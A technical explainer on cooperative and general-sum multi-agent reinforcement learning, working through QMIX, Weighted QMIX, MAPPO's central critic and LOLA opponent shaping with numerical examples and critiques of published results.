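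A larger prize would help, but more training or a larger network wouldn't, because this is already the best monotonic fit. Ranking A first fits the prize exactly, so its error stays at 288 however large the prize is. Ranking A last has an error of 0.8 × (prize + 12)², which is 320 for a prize of 8. The best fit therefore ranks A first once the prize exceeds about 6.97. VDN switches to A only when the prize exceeds 12, the point at which A's average payoff becomes higher than B's.

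### Why QMIX also fails with a prize of 8

The usual example of QMIX's limits is Son and colleagues' version of this game, which pays 8. They trained QMIX for 20,000 steps on random actions, so all nine action pairs came up about equally often. QMIX valued every pair containing A at −8.08 and the rest at about 0. Wang and colleagues got about −7.98 for the pairs with A. Both results match the fit that ranks A last, which values those pairs at exactly −8. That fit has an error of 320, but one that ranks A first would have an error of only 288. Monotonic mixing could therefore represent a better answer in this game, but training didn't find it.

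The likely reason is that training gets stuck in a local optimum. With a partner that chooses at random, A earns −5.33 on average and B earns −4, so early in training both agents learn to rank A below B. Small changes to the values then make the fit worse, so gradient descent cannot reach the other ranking. The tendency to prefer actions that do tolerably well with a random partner is called *relative overgeneralisation*.

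*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game as an example of the best monotonic fit choosing the wrong action. The fit it prints, with −12 for every pair containing A, has an error of 400, so it isn't the best one. The paper's general claim is still correct, as the version with a prize of 6 shows. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct example with a prize of 8. It compares the best fits for all possible rankings, but in its game two of the pairs without A have payoffs of 3 and 5. This increases the error of ranking A first, so the best fit selects the pair with a payoff of 5.

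This analysis assumes equal sampling, which real training doesn't have. QMIX agents usually take their favourite action and explore at random with a small probability ε, so the replay buffer contains far more examples of some action pairs than others. Data collected this way makes the team's current preference look right. With the prize of 8 and ε = 0.1, if both agents currently favour B, the average squared error is 0.44 with A ranked last and 8.68 with A ranked first. If both favour A, the error is 43.6 with A ranked last and 0.62 with A ranked first.

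In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran the game with a prize of 12 and this kind of exploration. Equal sampling would clearly favour A, but QMIX still learned a policy that earned 0. It estimated the value of "both A" at −12, whereas equal sampling with A ranked last would have given −7.2. This suggests that the winning pair had almost disappeared from the data.

### Weighted QMIX

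Monotonic mixing doesn't prevent agents from playing well. If both agents simply ranked A first, they would win the prize. The trouble is that QMIX tries to fit the values of bad joint actions as closely as those of good ones, and sacrifices the best action to do so. Weighted QMIX keeps the same mixing network but changes what counts as a good fit:

minimise the sum of w(s, a) × (target − Q_tot)².

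The *central* weighting gives the best joint action weight 1 and all others a smaller weight α. With a prize of 6 and α = 0.5, ranking A first gives an error of 144 and ranking it last gives 216, so the team now chooses A. The *optimistic* weighting gives weight 1 to every joint action that Q_tot currently undervalues and α to the others, because any of the undervalued actions might be the best.

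Nobody knows the best joint action in advance, so Rashid and colleagues train a second joint value network without the monotonic constraint. QMIX's agents select a joint action, and the second network estimates its value. This estimate provides the training targets and, in the central version, helps to set the weights.

Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved a chase with eight predators, in which the team lost 2 points of reward whenever a predator tried to capture the prey alone. QMIX never reached a positive return. Weighted QMIX also coped better with exploration in StarCraft. When the agents phased out random actions over 1 million steps, instead of the usual 50,000, it clearly beat QMIX in two of the easier battles. In a harder battle, only Weighted QMIX with the longer exploration learned a good policy.

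Weighted QMIX requires training a second network and choosing a weight α. In a StarCraft battle named "corridor", ordinary QMIX with long exploration was the only method to win any games. Weighted QMIX improved a lot there after a change to the second network's design, so that network was at least partly responsible for the earlier failure.

Rashid and colleagues also prove that Weighted QMIX recovers the best joint action if α is small enough, but Tao and colleagues give a game in which it fails to settle on that action for any α. A smaller game shows how this can happen. Agent 1 chooses A or C, and agent 2 chooses A or B. The pair (A, A) earns the team a reward of 4, (A, B) and (C, B) earn 3, and (C, A) earns −12. If agent 2 ranks A first, the fit has to give (C, A) and (C, B) the same value, which produces an error of 112.5α. If agent 2 ranks B first, the fit only has to give (A, A) and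 (A, B) the same value, and the error is less than α. The second fit therefore has the smaller error for every α. Under that fit, (A, A) ties for the highest team value, but agent 2 prefers B, so the team gets 3.

### Does the limit matter in practice?

Whether QMIX fails depends on how heavily the team is penalized for one agent's mistake at a single step. Son and colleagues varied this penalty in a chase where two predators had to catch the prey together. With a small penalty for catching it alone, QMIX learned to hunt. With four predators and larger penalties, it learned to run away from the prey. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern with eight agents. Every method did well without a penalty, but as the penalty grew, the existing methods learned to avoid capturing the prey. Weighted QMIX did adequately only at moderate penalties.

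QMIX's limit does much less harm in StarCraft battles. Tao and colleagues argue that monotonic methods suit these battles because one unit's action at one step barely affects the outcome. Their results support this. QMIX was among the best methods in three battles and the worst in one, while Weighted QMIX was among the best in one and the worst in two. Tao and colleagues' own method, which fits the values in several rounds and ignores any joint action no better than the previous choice, was among the best in six. So removing QMIX's limit doesn't always improve results, even when the replacement is better in theory.

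Hu and colleagues go further and argue that QMIX doesn't need the constraint at all. When they removed only the constraint, the network fitted all nine payoffs correctly in the game with a prize of 12, and the agents chose A. A version without the constraint also beat QMIX in three StarCraft battles and three simulated football tasks, but there they had also changed the learning target and added a reward for visiting unfamiliar states, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dropping the constraint.

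The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its experiments. The argument is that if the network fits every payoff exactly but the agents' individually preferred actions don't make up the best joint action, this solution is an unstable saddle point and learning will move away from it. But the loss in the proof is a weighted sum of squares, which can't be negative and is zero at these solutions, so they are minima rather than saddle points.

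The original design remains in use. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), for instance, uses the same non-negative mixing network to coordinate teams of language models.

### Why QMIX needs a single reward

The target y can include only one reward. QMIX trains the individual values only through Q_tot, with no separate targets for them.

Giving each robot its own reward and its own mixing network wouldn't solve this. The eastbound robot's target would then include a maximum over both robots' actions, which assumes that the westbound robot will do whatever is best for the eastbound one. That assumption is reasonable for teammates with the same reward, but not for opponents or for robots with separate rewards.

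To run QMIX in a game with individual rewards, an experimenter therefore has to combine the rewards into one number, usually their sum or average. This can remove the conflict the game was meant to test. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, for example, giving way becomes each robot's better choice whatever the other does, so QMIX should learn it easily. The result would show that QMIX can solve an easy team problem, but not whether self-interested robots would learn to cooperate.

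In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to zero, so QMIX can't learn anything from the total. It can still train one team in a contest if it treats the opponents as part of the environment, as in the StarCraft tests, where the built-in AI controlled the opposing team.

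## How does MAPPO work, and does its central critic matter?

MAPPO trains a policy for each agent, together with a critic that uses information from the whole team. Unlike MADDPG and QMIX, it has no replay buffer. It collects a batch of experience with the current policies, learns from it briefly and throws it away. Its learning rule comes from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a single-agent method from 2017 that limits how much each batch can change the policy.

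### The clipped update

The ordinary policy gradient is valid only for data that the current policy produced, so each batch is strictly good for one step. PPO takes several steps on the same batch and keeps track of how far the policy has moved in the meantime. For this it uses the *probability ratio*

ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o),

where π_old is the policy that collected the data. A ratio of 1.5 means that the action has become one and a half times as likely.

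PPO also needs the *advantage* A, which is how much better an action turned out than the critic's estimate. The critic estimates V, the value of a situation, and doesn't take the action as input. After one step, the error in its estimate is

δ_t = r_t + γV(next situation) − V(current situation),

which was 0.13 in the earlier example of robot A stepping aside. Most versions add the errors from later steps with shrinking weights:

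A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, the advantage relies on the critic after a single step. With λ = 1, it uses the real rewards up to the end of the episode, which is noisier but doesn't depend on the critic's estimates of later situations. A common choice is 0.95.

PPO then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.

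Suppose robot A stepped aside when its policy gave that action a probability of 0.25, the advantage was 0.5, and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.30 makes the ratio 1.2 and the objective 0.6. At 0.40, the unclipped term would be 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the clipped term is still 0.6, and PPO takes the smaller of the two. The objective is flat from 0.30 upwards, so updates from this record stop raising the probability there. If the advantage were −0.5, they would stop lowering it at 0.20. Taking the smaller term also lets PPO correct mistakes. If updates from other records had lowered the probability of this good action to 0.10, PPO would use the unclipped term, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is smaller than the clipped term, and updates from this record would raise the probability again.

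Even with clipping, other records in the batch can move the probability past 0.30, so this isn't a hard limit. Clipping does nothing on the first step, when every ratio is 1, so it matters only because PPO reuses the batch for later steps.

MAPPO clips each agent's probability ratio separately, but the ratio for the joint action is the product of all the agents' ratios, so the joint policy can change much more than any single agent's. If ten agents each make their chosen action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes about 6.2 times as likely. With individual ratios of 1.05, it becomes only about 1.6 times as likely.

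### What MAPPO adds

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, didn't set out to invent an algorithm. They wanted to show that PPO, which many researchers thought too wasteful with data for multi-agent work, does well in teams after a few changes:

- The critic's input includes global information that the agent itself can't see. Unlike MADDPG's critic, it doesn't include anyone's actions.
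- Agents with the same kinds of observations and actions use *parameter sharing*: one policy network and one critic network serve them all, and learn from everyone's data.
- *Value normalisation* rescales the critic's targets by their running average and standard deviation, so that the critic doesn't have to chase numbers that change size as the agents improve.

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced IPPO (independent PPO), which is MAPPO with a critic that sees only the agent's own observation. IPPO agents usually share their networks too, so Amato counts IPPO as centralised training despite its name. Comparing MAPPO with IPPO therefore tests the effect of what the critic sees, not whether agents could learn just as well alone.

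MAPPO has no special mechanism for credit assignment. The teammates share a reward and the critic estimates the same team return for all of them, so they all get essentially the same advantage at each step. The update therefore reinforces the actions of an idle robot as well as those of the partner that made the delivery. Only averaging over many episodes can separate their contributions.

### The tests of 2021

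Yu and colleagues ran MAPPO and IPPO on four sets of cooperative tasks. In three of the particle-world tasks from the MADDPG paper, with ten seeds each, MAPPO performed about as well as QMIX throughout and beat MADDPG in the speaker-and-listener task. IPPO's final performance was slightly lower than MAPPO's in two of the three tasks.

They also used 23 StarCraft battles, with six seeds each and up to 10 million steps of experience. A run's score was its median win rate over the last ten evaluations, each of 32 games. The table gives the median score across runs, in per cent, for six of the harder battles. The third column comes from a separate test in which each agent had its own networks.

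| Battle | MAPPO | MAPPO without sharing | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 44.4 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 13.0 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 37.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 11.4 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 82.2 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | not tested | 69.5 | 39.1 |

MAPPO at least matched QMIX in all 23 battles, but some of the leads are small, and some of the medians come from runs that varied widely. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the standard deviation across MAPPO's six runs was 34 points. The ranking could also depend on when training stopped. After shorter training in MMM2, QMIX was at 82.8%, MAPPO at 51.6% and IPPO at 26.6%.

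The gap was much wider in six scenarios from a football simulator, again with six seeds. MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%, with the same number of samples. Each player observes the full state in these scenarios, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same algorithm and this result is not evidence for or against the central critic.

The last test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89, out of a possible 25. With five, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75. VDN, the method that sums individual values, scored 21.28 in an earlier paper. These averages come from as few as three seeds. The best five-player runs were much closer, at 23.16 for MAPPO and 22.54 for IPPO, so much of IPPO's deficit came from its weaker runs.

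Yu and colleagues report that they tuned QMIX and MADDPG with searches as large as MAPPO's, but the options they list allow many more combinations for MAPPO than for QMIX.

### Which choices mattered

Parameter sharing made by far the biggest difference in the table. In MMM2, MAPPO dropped 78 points without it and 4 points with a local critic. In the easier battles, separate networks did almost as well. Sharing helps because the shared networks learn from all the agents' data, and the battles contain many units that need similar skills.

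Value normalisation was critical in the particle-world task where agents spread out over landmarks and returns range from below −200 to 0. In StarCraft, it improved the final result or made training more stable on several maps, and it never did harm.

MAPPO performed worse when it reused data too often. Researchers training single agents commonly split a batch into 32 or 64 parts and go through it tens of times. With 15 passes, MAPPO learned poor policies in the hardest StarCraft battles, while 5 or 10 passes worked well. MAPPO failed on every map selected for the splitting test when the batch was split into four parts, and leaving the batch whole was best on 22 of 23 maps. Batches also had to be large enough, but increasing them beyond a certain size only wasted experience.

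Clipping had a similar effect. With ε = 0.05, MAPPO learned more slowly on some maps but consistently reached high final performance, while values of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies. Yu and colleagues recommend staying below 0.2, although their own main StarCraft runs used 0.2 on most maps. They suspect that fewer passes over the data and tighter clipping both help because they limit how much each agent's policy changes while the others are learning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had reached a similar view with IPPO. Without clipping, it did poorly on all six maps they studied, and a lower learning rate didn't make up for this, so clipping does more than slow learning down.

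The critic's input also affected performance, and more information wasn't always better. Joining all the agents' observations end to end worked badly, especially in large teams, because the input was so long. The global state that StarCraft provides worked better but was still inadequate in the harder battles, because it omits details specific to each agent, such as its identity and available actions. The best inputs combined that state with the agent's own observation, and removing duplicated features helped further on a few maps. MAPPO's scores in the table use this trimmed input.

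This probably explains an early disagreement about the central critic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared IPPO with the MAPPO results published at the time and found that IPPO won far more often, for instance 80% to 0% on the "corridor" map. When they gave their own IPPO a critic based on the full state, it did much worse on several hard maps. A year later, Yu and colleagues tested both methods on "corridor", where MAPPO won 100% and IPPO 98.4%. The gap in the first comparison came from a poor critic input and an immature implementation.

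### What the central critic contributes

Once both versions work properly, the central critic adds little in StarCraft. IPPO came within four points of MAPPO in 22 of the 23 battles. The exception was 27m_vs_30m, the battle with the largest team in the table, where MAPPO led by 24 points. The other clear gain was in Hanabi with three or more players.

Theory gives some reason to expect small differences between central and local critics. As the MADDPG section explained, Lyu and colleagues proved that the two give the same policy gradient on average if both are accurate. They illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The best pair of actions scores 11, but if one agent plays its part in that pair and its partner picks the second action, the team scores −30. With a partner that chooses at random, the agent's action in the best pair is therefore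 worth −6.3 on average, while a safe action is worth 3.7. A central critic can give the best pair its correct value of 11. But the agent can't choose its partner's action, so its updates average over the partner's choices, which gives −6.3 again. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the agents settled on a safe pair that scores 5, while a single controller choosing both actions found the best pair.

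This is relative overgeneralisation, which also affects QMIX. A central critic doesn't solve it, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO can suffer from it too. They suspect that it rarely arises in StarCraft battles, because these battles spread a hard joint decision over many easier steps.

Lyu and colleagues use a breakfast game to illustrate their other result, that a central critic makes the policy gradient at least as noisy as a local critic does. Suppose one agent chooses cereal and the other chooses milk or vodka at random. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, and cereal with vodka earns 0. A central critic values cereal at 3 when the other agent chooses milk and 0 when it chooses vodka, while a local critic always values it at the average, 1.5.

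But this result doesn't apply straightforwardly to MAPPO. The proof is about critics that take actions as input and whose values directly weight the update, and the critics in MAPPO and IPPO don't take actions as input. The breakfast game also has no hidden state, so both methods learn the average payoff and subtract it from the reward received. Their updates are therefore identical, and IPPO has all the noise that the theorem attributes to a central critic.

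Central and local critics differ only when something is hidden from the agent, and then a central critic can reduce noise. Suppose robot A can't see whether robot B is carrying a parcel, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If B has a parcel, the team is about to earn 1 whatever A does. Otherwise it earns nothing. A local critic estimates 0.5, so A's action gets an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5 by luck. A central critic is told about the parcel, so it correctly estimates 1 or 0 and gives A's action an advantage of zero. Hanabi resembles this case, since MAPPO's critic is given the player's own cards, which the player can't see. But a central critic can also add noise, because its estimates of later situations vary with what the agent can't see, while a local critic averages over it. Which algorithm has the noisier updates therefore depends on the task and on λ.

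Experiments with simpler actor-critic methods also show no general advantage for either central or local critics. Lyu and colleagues, who mostly used 20 runs per method, found that the two performed similarly in most tasks, though local critics were steadier in a few. When they enlarged the grid in a task where agents must catch a moving target together, the central critic did worse than local critics. In other tasks, a central critic's steadier learning targets can offset its noisier policy updates.

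### When the critic knows too much

A critic can also mislead the agents if it receives the true state but not their observations. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows this with the Dec-Tiger problem, in which two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening gives a reward of -2 and a hint about the tiger's location that is correct 85% of the time. The agents get the highest reward, 20, by opening the safe door together.

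In one example, two agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. A critic given only the tiger's position values listening at −18.2, wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard. Yet once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening again and then opening the right-hand door is worth about 17.9. (The paper gives 19.9, which leaves out the penalty for listening.) Because the critic's input already includes the tiger's position, its values can't reflect the benefit of finding out where the tiger is, and agents trained on them have no reason to gather information.

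Giving the critic both the state and the agents' observation histories makes the average gradient correct again. This critic is the noisiest option in theory, but it usually did best in the paper's harder tasks, and the paper recommends it as the default for an unfamiliar problem. MAPPO's better critic inputs are close to this combination, since they include the global state and the agent's own observation and often pass through a network with memory.

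A state-only critic can bias MAPPO's updates, but only through its estimates of later situations. Its estimate of the current situation adds no bias, because the update subtracts it whichever action the agent took. The bias would therefore vanish with λ = 1 and complete episodes, but some remains at λ = 0.95.

The problem rarely shows up in the standard benchmarks. In StarCraft, what a unit can't see seldom affects what it should do, and state-only critics did best in most of the battles in the paper. In one box-pushing task, the bias even helped. Agents with a state-only critic learned to push the box to a distant target worth 100, while agents with unbiased critics learned to push it to a nearby one worth 10.

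### Which parts survive separate rewards

Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO only on tasks with shared rewards and discrete actions, and nearly all had agents of the same type. MAPPO's clipped update works with any reward, including when each robot has its own, because it needs only an agent's own ratio and advantage. It still limits sudden changes in behaviour, but it does not encourage cooperation between robots that each maximise their own reward.

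If the robots have different rewards, each needs its own critic, as in MADDPG, because one value estimate can't predict two different returns. Each critic can still receive information from all the robots during training, if their owners allow it. Value normalisation also needs separate statistics for each robot, or a robot with large rewards would set the scale for one with small rewards.

Parameter sharing is the hardest part to transfer. It assumes that the agents have matching observations and actions and that similar behaviour suits them all. Amato notes that agents sharing a network can still act differently if they observe different things or if the input includes an agent number. Without such a difference, the two robots can't learn that one should give way and the other drive on.

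Robots that share a network still have separate interests. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier, each robot earns a higher reward by refusing to give way, so training on either robot's data moves the shared policy towards refusal. But both robots change together, so neither faces an opponent that learns separately. This is self-play, and its results may not hold for two robots trained by different companies.

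Yu and colleagues' results without shared networks are therefore more relevant to such robots, and those results were much weaker in the hard battles. HAPPO, a variant that Amato describes, also gives each agent its own network and updates the agents one at a time. Its proof of steady improvement covers teams in which every agent sees the full state.

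## How does LOLA work, and why can it lead selfish learners to cooperate?

MADDPG and MAPPO can train robots with separate rewards, but neither gives a robot a reason to give way when refusing pays better. LOLA can, without changing anyone's reward. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, started from the fact that the other agent is learning too. To an ordinary learner this is a nuisance, because it makes the environment shift. A LOLA agent tries to influence what the other agent learns, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. ("Opponent" here means any other learning agent, even one whose interests partly match.)

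### The update

Let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters of the two robots' policies, and let V_A and V_B be their expected returns, which depend on both sets of parameters. A *naive learner* raises its own return as if the other robot's policy were fixed:

θ_A ← θ_A + δ ∇_A V_A(θ_A, θ_B),

where ∇_A is the gradient with respect to θ_A and δ is the step size.

A LOLA robot maximises the return it will get after B's next learning step. It assumes that B is a naive learner with learning rate η, so B's next step will be

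Δθ_B = η ∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B),

and A's objective is V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B). If the step is small, this is approximately

V_A(θ_A, θ_B) + Δθ_B · ∇_B V_A(θ_A, θ_B).

B's step depends on θ_A, because what B learns depends on how A behaves. Differentiating through that step gives the LOLA update:

θ_A ← θ_A + δ [ ∇_A V_A + η (∇_B V_A)ᵀ ∇_A∇_B V_B ].

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient, and the second is the *shaping term*, which multiplies how much A gains from a change in B's policy by how much A can alter the direction of B's learning. If either factor is zero, A learns exactly as a naive learner would. A uses B's return only to predict what B will learn, so A remains entirely selfish.

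The full derivative has a third term, because ∇_B V_A also depends on θ_A. Foerster and colleagues omitted it to focus on shaping the opponent's learning, but it matters for later repairs to the method.

The update requires B's policy parameters, rewards, learning rule and learning rate. MADDPG can also use the other agents' policies in training, but only to predict their next actions, not how their policies will change. As with MADDPG, a model fitted to B's observed actions can replace B's true policy. In simple repeated games, this version still uses B's payoffs and assumes that B takes one naive gradient step (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*). Robots from two different companies might not share their payoffs or learning rules. Some later methods, including the one in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player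 inference* (2026), have agents respond to their own history of play instead.

### Why reciprocity pays

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs we can read as minutes lost in the corridor. If both robots give way in turn, each gets −1. If only one gives way, it gets −3 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets −2.

Suppose the robots meet once, and A gives way with probability p and B with probability q. Their expected returns are

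V_A = 2q − p − 2 and V_B = 2p − q − 2.

B's gradient with respect to q is −1 whatever A does. A would benefit if B gave way more often, but A can't change what B learns, so the shaping term is zero. Two LOLA robots would therefore learn to refuse, as naive ones would.

Now suppose A gives way at k times B's rate, so that p = kq. A couldn't do this in a single encounter, but in repeated ones it can do something similar by responding to B's earlier moves. The returns become

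V_A = (2 − k)q − 2 and V_B = (2k − 1)q − 2.

Once k exceeds 0.5, B gains by giving way more often. If A were a naive learner, it would never learn to reciprocate this much, because its gradient with respect to k is −q. That gradient includes the time A loses now by giving way more often, but not how B will respond.

The shaping term is η × (2 − k) × 2, or 2η(2 − k). With q = 0.2, k = 0 and η = 0.1, the ordinary gradient is −0.2 and the shaping term is +0.4. The total is +0.2, so A learns to reciprocate more.

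We can check this by following B's next step. If k stays at 0, B's gradient is −1, q falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and A's return is −1.8. If A raises k to 0.1, B's gradient is −0.8, q falls only to 0.12, and A's return is −1.772. B learns to refuse in both cases, but more slowly when A reciprocates a little, and A gains more from even this small slowdown than it loses by reciprocating.

To learn reciprocity, A has to take into account that B's step depends on k; predicting the step isn't enough. Suppose A correctly predicts that q will fall to 0.1 but treats this as a fact it can't influence. Its gradient with respect to k is then −0.1, which is weaker than −0.2 but still points towards refusal.

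The level of cooperation also depends on the assumed learning rate η. If both robots always give way (q = 1 and k = 1), A's ordinary gradient is −1 and its shaping term is 2η, so A keeps reciprocating fully only if η is at least 0.5. With η = 0.1, the updates to k and q are both zero at k = 0.5 and q = 0.3, where B gives way 30% of the time and A 15%. A LOLA agent looks only one learning step ahead, so when η is small, its update includes too little of the benefit of cooperation to sustain full cooperation.

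### Results in the repeated game

In the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the same two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96 and let each agent remember only the previous round. A policy then consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Because the policies are this simple, the expected returns and their gradients have exact formulas.

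This game has many equilibria. In one, both agents always defect. In another, both play *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. The discount factor is high enough that a selfish agent does best by cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, as in the earlier example of robots that refuse forever after one refusal.

Two naive learners usually learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. Early in training, the partner's random policy doesn't respond reliably to what the agent does, so each time the agent cooperates, it lowers its own reward by 1 and gets little in return.

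Foerster and colleagues ran each pairing 50 times, first with exact gradients and then with gradients estimated from sampled games:

| Both agents | Gradients | Tit-for-tat | Average return per round (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Naive | Estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
| LOLA | Estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

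The returns are easier to interpret than the tit-for-tat scores. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated through tit-for-tat, the average return across all naive pairs would have been about −1.8, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that 20% of runs ended in cooperation. LOLA's return of −1.06 is close to the −1 of full cooperation.

LOLA also did better than naive learning against either kind of partner, so an agent choosing between the two rules would choose LOLA in both cases. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and another naive learner −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, another LOLA agent averaged −1.04 and a naive learner −1.54. Replacing one of two naive learners with a LOLA agent therefore helped the remaining naive learner too, raising its average from −1.99 to −1.54, although it gained less than the LOLA agent.

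This could lead to an arms race in which each agent tries to anticipate the other's anticipation. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order version of LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. It averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than ordinary LOLA would have done. In their tournament against several older learning algorithms, including Q-learning, LOLA had the highest average return. These tests cover only a few learning rules, and the paper leaves open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

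### Estimated gradients and later tests

In most environments there is no formula for the expected return, and the agents have to estimate the shaping term from sampled episodes. Foerster and colleagues estimate its second derivative as the average of

Σ_t γᵗ r_{B,t} (Σ_{l≤t} ∇_A log π_A)(Σ_{l≤t} ∇_B log π_B)ᵀ,

where r_{B,t} is B's reward at step t and the inner sums cover each robot's actions up to then. This multiplies every reward B receives by a measure of how both robots' earlier actions contributed to it. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes.

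*DiCE* (2018) introduced an estimator that lets an agent differentiate directly through one or more successive simulated learning steps of its opponent. With batches of only 64, the original LOLA showed no stable learning in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while the new version, LOLA-DiCE, reached high joint returns. These results were averaged over five runs. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later reported that the released code used one fixed seed and that its results at the default settings were highly sensitive to the choice of seed. In tests with ten seeds, the main problem was still noise in the estimated second derivatives.

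The result with exact gradients has held up better. Lee, Wang and colleagues reproduced it with the original payoffs and got −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners. They also entered a version of LOLA with a fitted model of its opponent in a tournament of nine methods, using the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 from the earlier corridor example. This version came second, averaging 1.96 per round.

Against a naive learner, LOLA scored 2.90 and its opponent 2.60, both close to the 3 that each player gets for mutual cooperation. The tournament's winner scored 3.96 against the same naive learner, which scored 0.90. So LOLA mostly drew the naive learner into cooperation, while the winner exploited it. But the naive learner suited LOLA well because it used the learning rule and learning rate that LOLA assumed. Against five of the other methods, LOLA scored only 1.31 to 1.77, much closer to the 1 that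 each player gets for mutual defection.

LOLA also did less well against a copy of itself. It scored 0.43 on a scale where the worst method scored 0 and the best, whose copies cooperated in about 93% of rounds, scored 1. This doesn't contradict the result with exact gradients, because the average includes early rounds, when the agents had learned little, and both copies worked from fitted models. How an agent represents its policy can also matter. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA often ended in unconditional defection when neural networks replaced the five probabilities.

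### Why LOLA can leave a stable outcome

A *fixed point* is a set of policies at which every agent's ordinary gradient is zero, so naive learners would stay there. It is *stable* if, roughly, small disturbances don't grow. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) showed that LOLA agents can move away from such a point and end up worse off.

At a fixed point, A can't gain by changing its own policy alone, so the first term of its update is zero. But A might still gain if B changed its policy, and A might still be able to affect what B learns. If so, the shaping term isn't zero, and A keeps changing its policy.

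Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, and each rider wants to minimise a loss:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

The first part of each loss penalises riders who work against each other, and the second rewards each rider for pedalling forwards. Every pair of forces with x + y = 1 is a stable fixed point, and at each of these points the two losses add up to zero.

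Suppose both riders use LOLA with a learning rate of 0.1 and start at x = y = 0.5. Each rider predicts that if it pedals harder, the other will learn to ease off, which would reduce its own loss. Each therefore increases its force by 0.04 on the first step, although both ordinary gradients are zero. They continue until x + y = 4/3, where each has a force of 2/3 and a loss of 4/9, up from 0 at the start. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant" because each rider expects the other to give in.

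For a general learning rate α, LOLA can settle only where

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

A smaller α brings this value closer to 1 but slows learning. The value exceeds 1 only for positive α below 0.25, although the paper says it does so for every positive α. Above 0.25, the updates move away from the settling point, so LOLA doesn't converge.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

One way to fix this is to remove the shaping term but keep predicting the opponent's next step, an older method that Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead. Its correction to the ordinary gradient comes from the term that Foerster and colleagues left out. This correction is zero at a fixed point because the opponent's predicted step there is zero. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough.

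However, LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. This agrees with the earlier example, where predicting B's step weakened A's push towards refusal but didn't reverse it. Their defection is also good evidence that LOLA's cooperation comes from shaping the opponent's learning and not just from anticipating it.

*Stable Opponent Shaping* (SOS) combines the two methods. Its update is

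LookAhead update + p × shaping term,

with p between 0 and 1. At p = 1 this is LOLA with the omitted term restored, and at p = 0 it is LookAhead. At every step, SOS calculates two limits on p and uses the smaller one:

1. If the shaping term points against the LookAhead update, SOS reduces p enough for the combined update to keep making progress in the LookAhead direction. A setting a, between 0 and 1, determines how much of that progress the shaping term may cancel.
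2. If the length of the agents' combined ordinary gradient falls below a threshold b, p can be no larger than the square of that length. Shaping therefore fades out near a fixed point.

At x + y = 4/3 on the tandem, the LookAhead term lowers each rider's effort and the shaping term raises it by the same amount, so LOLA stops there. With a = 0.5, SOS halves the shaping term, so both riders ease off and move back towards x + y = 1.

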